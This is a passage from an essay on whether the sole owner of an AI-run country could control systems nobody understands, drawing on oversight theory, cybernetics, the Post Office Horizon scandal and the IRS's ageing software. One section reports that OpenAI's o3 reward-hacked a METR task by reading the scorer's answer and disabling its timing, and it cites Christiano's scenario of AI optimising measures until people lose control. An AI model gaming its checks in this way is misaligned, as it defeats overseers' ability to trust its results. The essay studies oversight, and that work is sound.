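Political scientists have studied the same problem in the United States, where Congress hands broad powers to agencies whose work it can barely follow. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of supervising them. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for trouble by examining a sample of what an agency does. In a "fire alarm", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, object to it and seek a remedy, and then responds to their objections. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling because it sensibly preferred fire alarms, not because it was neglecting its duty, as critics had charged. Fire alarms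 take less of its time and effort, and they direct its attention to violations that somebody cares about.

Scholars dispute whether this amounts to control. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating power means giving it up. Others see how much oversight goes on and assume that it is enough. Both groups assume what they need to show, since a legislature can hold hearings every week and learn nothing from them. What it learns depends heavily on who raises the alarm. A company that complains about a regulator may be reporting an abuse, or it may dislike being regulated.

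Fire alarms are still the best answer to the problem of the dilettante and the expert, because the person who complains needs no expertise. A fisherman whose catch has spoiled knows that the power went off, even if he does not know why. The ruler does not need to know why either, and only has to take the complaint seriously and make somebody answer it.

### The Post Office and its computer

People raised this kind of alarm with Britain's state-owned Post Office for years, and it did not believe them. In 1999 the Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the difference. But Horizon had bugs, and some of the missing money had never existed.

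Courts convicted people because of Horizon's errors for 16 years, from 1999 to 2015, according to The Independent. There were hundreds of victims. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes some who were held responsible for small sums and others who were imprisoned for crimes they had not committed. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, heard from 298 witnesses and examined 2.2 million pages of documents. The Spectator's *Will anyone be held to account for the Post Office scandal?* (2025) reported his findings that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, another 59 contemplated suicide and ten attempted it.

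In his address on publishing the report, Sir Wyn blamed "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". The Post Office kept trusting the computer's records of what was happening in its branches over the accounts of the people who worked there. In *We apologise unreservedly*, its current chairman, Nigel Railton, admits that it "did not listen to postmasters".

A single shortfall could well have been theft, and Horizon's figures looked like good evidence of it. Only somebody who considered the hundreds of shortfalls across the country together would have seen that they looked much more like a fault in the software. Checks of individual cases all went wrong in the same way, because the evidence against each sub-postmaster came from the system that needed checking.

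Honest ignorance at the top only partly explains the case. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Sir Wyn was satisfied that senior employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make mistakes. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes his finding that a number of senior people knew of bugs in the early version and still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". So people inside the organisation knew about the problem and had reasons not to act on it. Horizon was also an ordinary accounting program, not AI, and experts could find its bugs once somebody let them look.

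An owner with an AI-run payment system would be more tempted than the Post Office was to trust the computer, because it would usually be right. If a thousand people complained that the system had wrongly refused their payments, and it had been right to refuse 990 of them, the owner would find it very easy to dismiss the other ten.

### Which of these an AI-run country would keep

The owner could still choose which AI systems run the organisation, in some ways more freely than a monarch could choose ministers, because an AI system has no private fortune or political allies. But the owner would need enough knowledge to tell whether a replacement would be better. The replacement would also have to be a different system that is ready to take over, since swapping one copy of a model for another changes nothing. The owner could also have different AI systems check one another, much as princes did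 with their councils, but might not be able to trust the results.

The owner could still use police patrols too, though the inspectors would face all the difficulties of overseeing work they no longer do. They would be most useful for checking things that anyone can see. An inspector who drives to a warehouse and counts the spare transformers does not need to understand the grid or rely on its own records. Such inspections are crude, but an owner should probably pay for a lot of them.

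Fire alarms would still come from the public, as long as there was one, but few would come from inside the organisation. Residents might do hardly any of the work in the owner's country, but they would still eat, travel and pay bills, and they would notice when these things went wrong. The people who used to give warnings from inside would be gone. No clerk would mention over lunch that the credit rule was catching sound businesses, and no engineer would refuse to sign off on a transformer.

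People can complain only about harm they can feel. Nobody writes to the owner about a transformer that is wearing out too fast or a shipping contract that went to another country. People may also blame the wrong thing. The cold-storage firm would complain about its credit rating, customers would complain about the price of fish, and neither would mention a delayed freighter.

The owner could at least make sure to hear complaints, by letting a newspaper criticise the ports or a court order the payment system's operators to produce their records. Neither would be a rival, because the owner would keep the final say. The owner would then be like Weber's constitutional king, who often had more influence over his officials than an absolute monarch did. But when the newspaper reports that fish is rotting in the north, the owner still has to work out what to order, and its reporters are unlikely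 to know.

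## Can an owner control what they do not understand?

An owner who reads that fish is rotting in the north can order the grid system to keep the cold stores running before looking for the cause. If the fish then stays frozen, the owner has changed an outcome without understanding the system. Many writers on AI would doubt that anyone could do this reliably. Liu and Xu (2025) say in *Human-controllable AI* that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how an AI system makes its decisions.

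Control takes at least four abilities, which require very different amounts of understanding. To set an aim, the owner has to know what they want and be able to state it. They don't need to know how a transformer works, although someone who knew more about cold storage might have worded the order for cheap electricity better. To notice when the system departs from that aim, they have to recognise a bad result and have a way to see it that doesn't depend on the system. To change course, they have to know what a change would do, or be able to try one safely and see what happens. To get through a shutdown, they need food in the warehouses and a way to pay wages. That last ability requires almost no understanding of the system, and an owner who understood the system perfectly could still lack it.

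### Ten responses to a thousand problems

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave a mathematical reason to think that one person can control only so much. His law of requisite variety states that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances needing different responses. He presented regulation as a game on a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. This is his simplest table:

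| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants outcome *a* can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with response β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. A regulator who has only α gets *b*, *a* or *c*, depending on the disturbance.

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the regulator can get the same outcome from two disturbances only by responding to them differently. Suppose the ports face 1,000 disturbances of this kind and the owner has 10 responses. Any one outcome appears at most once in each of the ten columns, so the owner can produce it for at most ten disturbances. The 1,000 disturbances therefore lead to at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the owner can achieve it for at most 1% of the disturbances.

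This count gives a daily nuisance the same weight as a storm that comes once in a century. Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is on average, so that frequent events matter more. If *D* is the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, then

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*)

The middle term is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, so the minimum uncertainty about the outcome is then *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). With 1,000 equally likely disturbances and 10 equally common responses, this minimum is 9.97 − 3.32, or about 6.64 bits, which again corresponds to 100 outcomes. The formula assumes that for any given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

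The two versions can give an owner very different impressions. If one disturbance accounts for 99% of days and the other 999 share the remaining 1%, *H*(*D*) is about 0.18 bits, and the minimum cannot be higher than that. The ports could run almost uniformly for years, but at least 100 outcomes would still be possible, nearly all of them on rare days the owner had never seen.

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss ways to build effective controllers. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it describes how someone can fill in a table. Whether the owner's ports are like such a table is a question of fact. If the warehouses hold a month's food, a late ship, a storm and a strike may all have the same outcome, full shops, even if nobody responds. Ashby allowed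 for such repeats. If an outcome can appear up to 20 times in a column of the table, the minimum drops from 100 outcomes to 5. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in quite a complex environment.

### What delegation adds

Ashby applied his law to dictators and concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this. One of his exercises illustrates the reasoning with a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, a total of 360,000 bits. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, his orders could match less than 4% of the divisions' combined 10 million bits.

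But generals have officers. Three officers with ten responses each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations between them, which could be enough for 1,000 disturbances if the combinations produce the right outcomes. Ashby's theory also includes a controller who only chooses the target, while a regulator deals with the disturbances. In the small table, the controller asks for *a*, *b* or *c*, and the regulator picks the column. If the regulator is perfect and obedient, the controller has complete control over the outcome without knowing anything about the disturbances, so by Ashby's reasoning an owner can control a system they do not understand.

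But real regulators are not perfect. If the AI systems could depart from the owner's target in 1,000 ways that each needed a different correction, the owner would have to regulate them, and an owner with ten responses would again be left with at least 100 outcomes. The owner could have another AI system regulate them, but somebody would have to check that system too.

Ashby thought that a regulator with fixed capacity should look for patterns in the disturbances, because many that look different may need the same response. For example, when an update causes trouble, software engineers go back to the last version that worked, often before they know what went wrong. An owner could do the same with the berthing system and correct hundreds of different faults with one order. This works only if the old version still suits the ports, so it is better for a fault that began last week than for one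 that began five years ago.

### Does a controller need a model?

A later theorem, from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to show that control requires understanding. The paper's title is much better known than the proof. Conant and Ashby considered a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy.

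If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it is not the best possible regulator. It could reduce the variation in outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one. A best regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but doing so does not reduce the variation. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between states and responses a model.

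The proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, in which case it is only "unnecessarily complex". Their definition of a model also requires very little. A card in the harbour office listing a response to each kind of weather would qualify, even though the clerk who follows it might be unable to explain or predict anything. Low variation can also accompany a bad result, as in a port where no ship ever docks.

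Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that perform their tasks with no apparent model. They offer a replacement theorem. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about those surroundings that the agent updates as new information comes in. The beliefs may be trivial, though, and they partly depend on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. A thermostat would satisfy this theorem without being able to explain how the heating system works.

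A stronger result applies to systems more like those in the ports. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict its environment. Engineers could in principle recover these predictions by giving the agent either-or goals and noting which one it pursues. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

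√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal and *δ* is the agent's maximum rate of failure compared with the best possible agent. For goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate of a 50% chance is within about 10 percentage points. The margin for a 1% chance is about 2 points, so the agent could be that capable and still know nothing about the rare event. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and relaxes some of its assumptions.

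Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake can be reversed. But in the owner's country, one night of grid failures could destroy transformers that take years to replace.

These theorems apply to whatever does the regulating, not to an owner who sets targets and leaves the work to others. If the ports work well in difficult conditions, something probably contains a good model of them, but that can be the berthing system rather than the owner. The owner's control then depends on being able to direct and check that system, and people do something similar every day with experts they don't understand.

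### Passengers, patients and shareholders

Airline passengers cannot fly, patients cannot operate on themselves, and most shareholders could not run the company they own. They usually get what they want anyway. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues have it, a passenger who wants to be in Rome by evening has control over where they end up, though none over the aircraft. Several safeguards make this possible, but the owner has only a weak version of most of them:

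| Safeguard | How it works for other people | What the owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Experienced pilots and surgeons examine new ones. | Tests on past cases, but perhaps no examiner who can do the job as well as the system |
| Liability | A pilot is on the same aircraft. Patients can sue a surgeon, and shareholders can dismiss a manager. | The power to replace a system, but nobody else to pay for the damage |
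| Second opinions | A surgeon who trained elsewhere can review the case. | Copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes |
| Exit | A passenger can take the train, and a shareholder can sell. | No other port, grid or payment system |
| Visible results | People notice crashes and deaths, and can compare thousands of flights and operations. | Visible queues and blackouts, but slower damage that nobody sees, and only one country |

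What the owner lacks most is the option of switching to a competitor. A passenger who distrusts an airline can book with another one without finding out what is wrong with the first. Passengers who stay also benefit, since an airline that loses customers has a reason to look for the problem. The owner gave this up by having no rivals. They could recover some of it by letting two independently built systems run different ports and sending more ships to the better one. Neither system could contest the owner's authority, but running both would cost more.

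In each of these cases, too, somebody understands what the passenger or patient does not. Engineers know why the aircraft stays up, and a surgeon can explain an operation to a colleague. The comparisons show that an owner doesn't have to understand a system personally, but in the owner's country nobody else understands it either.

Medicine provides harder cases, in which nobody understood the treatment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how these work. Doctors used both successfully because they gave them to many people and could see within minutes or hours whether they had worked. People can therefore control something that nobody can explain, at least when they can try it many times, see the results quickly and survive the failures.

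### Judging by results

The owner could treat the AI systems as doctors treated aspirin, keeping those that give good results and replacing those that don't. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation error-controlled, because the regulator reacts only after something has gone wrong. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only once the blood has become too cool. In an icy wind, nerves in the skin usually trigger this response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never remove all the variation in the outcome.

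A small drop in temperature does a cow little harm, and many of the ports' errors would also be minor. Results are a good guide when the owner can measure them, sees them promptly and can reverse them. A queue of ships meets all three conditions, because the owner can count the ships, will know within a day if there are too many, and can usually clear the queue. An overloaded transformer is easy to measure, but the damage may take years to show. The collapse of the grid is obvious at once, but the owner cannot reverse the deaths of patients when the hospitals lose power.

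An AI system may also satisfy a measure without achieving the aim behind it. If the owner judges the port by its queue, the berthing system could tell ships to wait off another country's coast until a berth is free. The queue would disappear, but the food would arrive just as late. Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning would make people far better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not what they want, such as less crime. People would correct the measures whenever they saw something wrong, but AI systems would get better at producing results that look good, until people lost control.

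In 2019 this was mainly a forecast. In June 2025 METR reported a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast piece of code. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program could not properly measure how long the code took. The result was excellent by the program's measure. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were likewise trying to satisfy a scoring program.

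METR caught o3 cheating by examining what the model had done. An owner who judges by results hopes not to need that kind of understanding. The cheating also depended on the model's access to the scoring program. Physical inspections would make cheating harder, but they cover only results that an inspector can see.

### What an off switch is worth

An owner who sees a bad result and cannot correct it can still stop the system. Bainbridge noted that a shutdown gives people time to think if it is simple and cheap. The owner's right to stop the ports would never change, but stopping them would do more harm as the country came to depend on them.

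Suppose the owner suspects a fault in the berthing system and would have to stop the ports for ten days to fix it. Let *C* be the cost of the stoppage, *L* the damage the fault would eventually do, and *p* the chance that the fault is real. If stopping would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile only when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the owner will tolerate any suspected fault that would do less than *C*/*p* in damage.

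| Ships that people can still handle without AI | Cost of a ten-day stop | Largest fault the owner tolerates if certain it is real | Largest fault the owner tolerates if 20% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of them | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| About half | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The amounts are invented, but other amounts would show the same pattern. Dependence multiplies the largest fault the owner will tolerate by 100, and doubt multiplies it by another five. An owner who at first stopped the ports over a $10 million fault, because an engineer could prove it was real, might later let a suspected $5 billion fault continue. Each decision would be sensible at the time. The calculation also counts only money. If stopping the grid would kill people, the owner might refuse to stop it for almost any suspected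 fault.

Understanding the system is therefore useful even to an owner who never gives a detailed order. Someone who can explain a strange reading can become nearly certain of a fault they had thought 20% likely, or rule it out. But understanding would not be enough for an owner in the bottom row, who would leave the ports running even if they were certain of a $900 million fault.

The owner has other ways to make a shutdown less harmful. They could stop one port at a time, or keep the payment system separate so that a fault in the grid does not also stop wage payments. With a month's food in the warehouses, a ten-day stop at the ports would be little more than an inconvenience. The stored food would also reduce the number of responses the owner needs, because many disturbances would no longer affect the shops. The owner needs to know very little about how the AI systems work to take these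 measures, and can test them by stopping a port on a quiet weekend.

Human skills are much easier to keep than to rebuild. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a threshold below which institutions can no longer afford to restore lost human ability, because immediate crises and more efficient AI systems take the money. In the paper's simulations, human ability falls to this threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard protections such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from a model rather than data from real institutions, so they are weak evidence of when this might happen. The mechanism is still plausible. Once the last crane crews retire, the owner would have to train new ones for years while the AI systems did the same work better and more cheaply.

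The owner's unlimited authority does not make this much easier either, because no order can produce an experienced crane crew on the morning of a shutdown. The owner has to pay for crews, warehouses and spare generators every year beforehand, and in most years will get nothing in return.

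## Would an owner without rivals still give up understanding?

Crane crews, full warehouses and harbour masters who can explain what the berthing system does all cost money every year. A company that paid for them while its competitors did not might go bankrupt. An owner without rivals could afford to keep paying, but might still decide to spend the money elsewhere.

### Where rivals enter the argument

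Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supplies. Companies that kept strict human oversight would then be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". A country that relied on people for defence or economic planning could likewise fall behind one that did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes managers who do not wish to give up authority but still hand over decisions, because "to do otherwise courts immediate economic disadvantage".

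Competition may also make people accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But the United States began its bomb project because it feared Germany would build one first, so Compton's limit shows that people can be cautious even in a race.

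Both papers also give reasons for delegation that would apply to an owner without rivals:

| Reason to hand decisions to AI | Does it need a rival? | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Those who keep people in charge lose to those who do not. | Yes | None, because nobody can take the owner's place |
| AI administrators work without rest and cost less in the long run. | No | More money for other purposes |
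| AI systems, if properly controlled, do not take bribes or build up power of their own. | No | Less need to rely on officials the owner distrusts |
| People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. | No | A shortage of harbour masters, perhaps before AI can replace them |
| Automated operations set a pace that only more automation can match. | No, though rivals may raise the pace | Pressure from the owner's own systems to automate the rest |

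An owner without rivals would still have reasons to want to delegate, but those reasons do not explain why an owner who saw the danger would be unable to stop.

Europe's landed aristocracies are a useful comparison, because they owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution. They also controlled the government and were well placed to provide the large investments that factories, canals and railways needed. Yet within about two centuries, most of the wealth and power belonged to other people.

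Part of this decline required competitors. Industrialists kept and reinvested some of the profits from each round of investment, so the landowners' share shrank. If newcomers take 1% of the old owners' share in each round, the old owners have 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of the total after *n* rounds, which is less than half after 69 rounds. An owner would not lose any share this way if nobody else were allowed to compete.

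But the landowners also had trouble understanding the new economy. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took most of what the tenant did not need to live on. He knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so he could not tell how much rent its owner could afford. The owner of the grid would have a similar problem even without rivals, because someone who does not know what a system could achieve cannot tell how much to demand from it.

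The comparison has limits. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, and in some countries revolutions took the aristocracy's power by force. There were also thousands of landowners, and each could profit by leasing land to a mill, even if mills were bad for landowners as a class. A sole owner could refuse to build the mill.

### What an owner can afford

An owner without rivals has slack, which means they can fall short of their best without being replaced. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One runs its AI systems as fast as possible and grows by 10% a year. The other keeps its systems slow and simple enough for people to follow, and grows by 5%. After 20 years the cautious country is 2.7 times as rich as it was at the start, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from half to 28%. After 50 years its share is 9%, and it may be unable to defend itself. If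 there were no other country, the cautious owner would be 11 times as rich after 50 years and as secure as ever.

The growth rates are invented, but they show why the usual argument depends heavily on rivals. The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes a related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He asks why the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power, if their AI systems did what they intended and could warn them of the danger. A sole owner could stop without anyone's agreement, but Davidson thinks even a few dozen people are probably few enough to agree, and would have time to do so because the danger would grow gradually.

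Davidson also tries to make the best case that everyone would lose power. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. He avoids a version in which a small elite is already in charge, because he finds it hard to argue that such an elite would lose power too. His best case therefore depends on competition, which an owner without rivals would not face.

In a reply to these notes, Jan Kulveit questions whether a few dozen people really control large states and companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation that is supposed to serve them. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either. Another commenter objects that kings noticed they were losing this power. Charles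 I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The British monarchy is therefore poor evidence about an owner whom nobody can challenge.

### Reasons to hurry without a race

An owner without rivals can choose to go slowly, but the longer they do, the larger the share of output they give up. In the example of the two growth rates, the cautious owner has 61% less output after 20 years than they could have had, and 90% less after 50. Some of the missing output would be medicines and flood defences. Even without competitors, a faster response to an epidemic saves lives, and an owner who cared about the northern towns would find it hard to keep vaccines waiting offshore until a harbour master understood the berthing plan. A selfish owner might be just as impatient, because they could fall ill themselves or want to see a great project finished before they die.

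The owner could also give up understanding gradually, without making one big decision to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people losing control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Suppose each decision to delegate cuts the ports' costs by 1% and also removes 1% of what the staff can still explain. After 100 such decisions, both costs and the staff's understanding have fallen to 37% of their original levels. An owner who would have rejected that change all at once might still accept every step.

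An owner who saw this coming could decide beforehand how much of the system people must always be able to explain, but would then need a way to tell when that limit had been reached. The accounts would show each saving within a month but not whether a harbour master could still explain last Tuesday's berthing plan, and the harbour master might not know either until somebody asked.

Even without outside rivals, the owner's employees would compete for promotion and money. If the manager of the ports automates a department and reports lower costs, the manager of the grid has a reason to do the same. The owner could make this worse by letting two AI systems compete for ships to keep an alternative available. A port that slowed down so that people could follow its decisions would lose traffic. Each port would be in the same position as the firms that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

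Unlike a firm, which cannot decide what its customers want, the owner makes the rules of this contest. They could send ships to the port whose staff best explained its decisions, or pay both ports the same. Competition inside the country therefore weakens the owner's position only if the owner rewards speed and low cost above everything else, although most people would do that without thinking.

### Technology that grows without rivals

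The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought people would lose control of their methods under any economic system. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used "technique" to mean all methods that aim at the greatest efficiency, including in government, medicine and factories. He claimed once people can measure which method works best, they no longer really choose it, because nobody can defend a worse one.

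Ellul asserts this more than he shows it. People choose less efficient methods when they care about something else. Some airports ban night flights so neighbours can sleep, although more flights would earn more money. An owner who cared enough about understanding could likewise forbid berthing rules that nobody could explain.

Ellul does give a mechanism: one invention creates a need for the next. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. Spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, until the power loom helped them catch up. In the ports, faster cranes would cover the quays with containers until the owner automated the lorries, and the lorries would then fill the warehouses. This could happen without a rival, because the owner only has to want the cargo to keep moving. But the textile makers had plenty of rivals,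 so Ellul's example cannot show how far the process would have gone without them.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that a complicated technology works only if people also supply everything it depends on, which may require them to reorganise much of their lives. They may then change their aims to suit what the technology can do, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, the owner wanted the northern towns to prosper, but the grid system can only deliver a steady supply of power. After a few years of reports about the power supply, the owner might come to regard a steady supply as the aim. The owner would then feel completely in control, because the system would meet its target every month.

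Winner's evidence for this includes large organisations that manage their own markets, or that look for a new mission to suit the equipment they already have. These organisations resemble an owner without rivals more closely than the textile makers do, because they have partly escaped competition. But Winner used them to illustrate a pattern, and did not count how many large organisations had kept their original aims.

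He also argued that people in modern societies depend on far more technology than any of them can understand, and that computers often hide this complexity without reducing it. This description is hard to dispute, but hardly anyone has had the authority to simplify the technology, so it does not show that someone with that authority would fail to do so.

### A tax system from the 1960s

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a better test than a textile mill because nobody competes with it to collect federal income tax. The IRS keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a 1960s computer system that also calculates taxes and refunds. Most of the agency's other systems depend on this file directly or indirectly, according to a statement by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) in Tax Notes.

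In June 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of significant risks to the system. Its code was written in two programming languages from the 1950s, and fewer people had the skills to work on it. According to MeriTalk, GAO said in a later warning that the IRS had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to update the system.

The IRS had begun work on a replacement in 2009. Potomac Officers Club's *GAO* reports that a key milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023. Nextgov's *A 60-year-old IRS IT system won't finish modernizing until 2030* (2021) reports that by October 2021 the IRS planned to replace only the core functions, and perhaps not before 2030. The IRS then suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to work it considered more urgent. GAO concluded in 2023 that nobody knew any longer when the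 IRS would finish.

Work resumed, and the IRS considered switching to a new system for individual accounts. It decided to wait until after the 2025 tax season, a delay that could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS had completed an early stage of the next part of the work by December 2024. But the IRS lost 450 information technology employees in February 2025, and in March it put 48 senior ones on leave, including 27 who were key managers or had been recruited for their expertise in its restructuring. It also closed its modernisation office. Over roughly the same period, Congress cut the extra money it had given the IRS in 2022 for all purposes from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion.

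This history suggests that an owner could lose understanding even by going slowly. The IRS changed its core system very slowly, but the number of people who could work on it still fell, because programmers retire and younger ones have little reason to learn a language that hardly anyone else uses. Even if an owner froze the ports' software tomorrow, it would have to train new people for anyone to understand that software in thirty years.

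Auditors described the loss in public for years, but it continued because there was usually something more urgent to do. Some of the delays were sensible, since a failed switch during tax season could hold up millions of refunds.

Still, the IRS lacks the owner's freedom, because Congress sets its budget and rival parties there disagree about how much it should get. An owner with undisputed authority could have paid for programmers every year. The case also doesn't show that competition would have helped, since many banks have competitors and still use programs of a similar age.

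The IRS also kept control of most of what mattered to it. It processed about 98% of the 177 million individual and business returns it received in the 2026 filing season, according to GAO figures reported by MeriTalk. Paper returns took longer, partly because the loss of experienced staff had delayed updates to other systems. With enough time and money, programmers can still learn the old code's language and work out what each part does, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model.

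### Monopolies that paid for understanding

American nuclear power plants have kept far more people who understand how they work. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, most of the plants belonged to companies that had a local monopoly and could normally pass reasonable costs on to customers. Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or supervised trainees working towards a licence, may operate a reactor's controls. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they continue training and take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Like pilots, operators practise for emergencies in simulators, which copy their own plant's control room.

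An owner could copy much of this for the ports and the grid. It shows that monopolies can pay for understanding over several decades, even when the spending brings no visible benefit in most years. But the companies did not do so entirely by choice. The operators at Three Mile Island had licences too, but investigators found their training poor. Standards rose after the accident destroyed a reactor, and the regulator could shut down any plant that failed to meet them.

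The IRS never faced that threat. GAO and TIGTA could report that it was running short of programmers, but they could not order it to stop processing tax returns until it had trained more. The contrast suggests that an owner without rivals can afford to maintain understanding, but that somebody still has to insist on it. The owner has no regulator, so nobody could make them train harbour masters in a year when the money would save lives elsewhere. They might do it after a serious accident, if the country recovered.

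Nuclear operators also have an easier system to learn. Engineers designed the reactors, know the physics and review important changes before making them. The ports' AI systems may change every week, so passing an examination on last month's system would not show much about whether someone understands the current one. The owner could slow the changes to match the training, but would lose the extra output that faster changes would have brought.

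### What an owner could learn from rivals

An owner without rivals has less reason to hurry, but also less to compare their results with. Suppose ships wait nine days for a berth at the owner's port. The AI system may be doing badly, or storms and a shallow harbour may make the wait unavoidable. If ships waited only four days at a rival port on the same coast, the owner would know that something was probably wrong. Kulveit and colleagues recognise a similar problem in measuring how well large systems serve people, because many lack "external reference points".

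The owner could compare their own ports with one another. Let *c* be the delay due to conditions that two ports share, such as the weather, and let *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> be the delays that their AI systems add. The difference in waiting times is

(*c* + *q*<sub>1</sub>) − (*c* + *q*<sub>2</sub>) = *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>

Comparing delays at the two ports cancels out the effect of the weather, so the owner can see which system is better without understanding either. But the comparison also cancels out any delay that both systems add. If the ports run copies of the same model, the difference may be zero whether the model wastes an hour or a week.

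Comparisons of this kind do not require competition. Households in England and Wales cannot switch water companies, because each company has a monopoly over the pipes in its area. The regulator, Ofwat, still compares the companies' costs when it decides how much they may charge. An owner could compare ports in the same way and investigate the slower one without taking away its ships.

Rivals also limit how long a bad arrangement can last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that customs that badly harmed a community usually disappeared when that community lost out to others. If a shipping company no longer understands its own systems and fails, other companies can take over its customers and avoid its mistake. So although competition pushes companies to give up understanding, it also removes some of those that go too far. If the sole owner's ports fail, no other company can take over.

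For a better comparison, the owner could keep running one port by methods that a harbour master can follow, with its own staff and a fair share of the traffic. Ships would usually wait longer there, and the difference would show roughly how much delay comes from keeping a port understandable. If ships ever waited longer at the other ports, the owner would have a reason to ask why, and staff who knew enough about ports to start looking for the answer.

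## Could AI advisers understand the system for the owner?

The owner might be able to do without those staff. An AI adviser could read every record from the ports, work out why ships wait longer at some of them, and tell the owner what to do about it. If the adviser were honest and shared the owner's goals, the owner could control the ports even though no person understood them.

### The case for a loyal adviser

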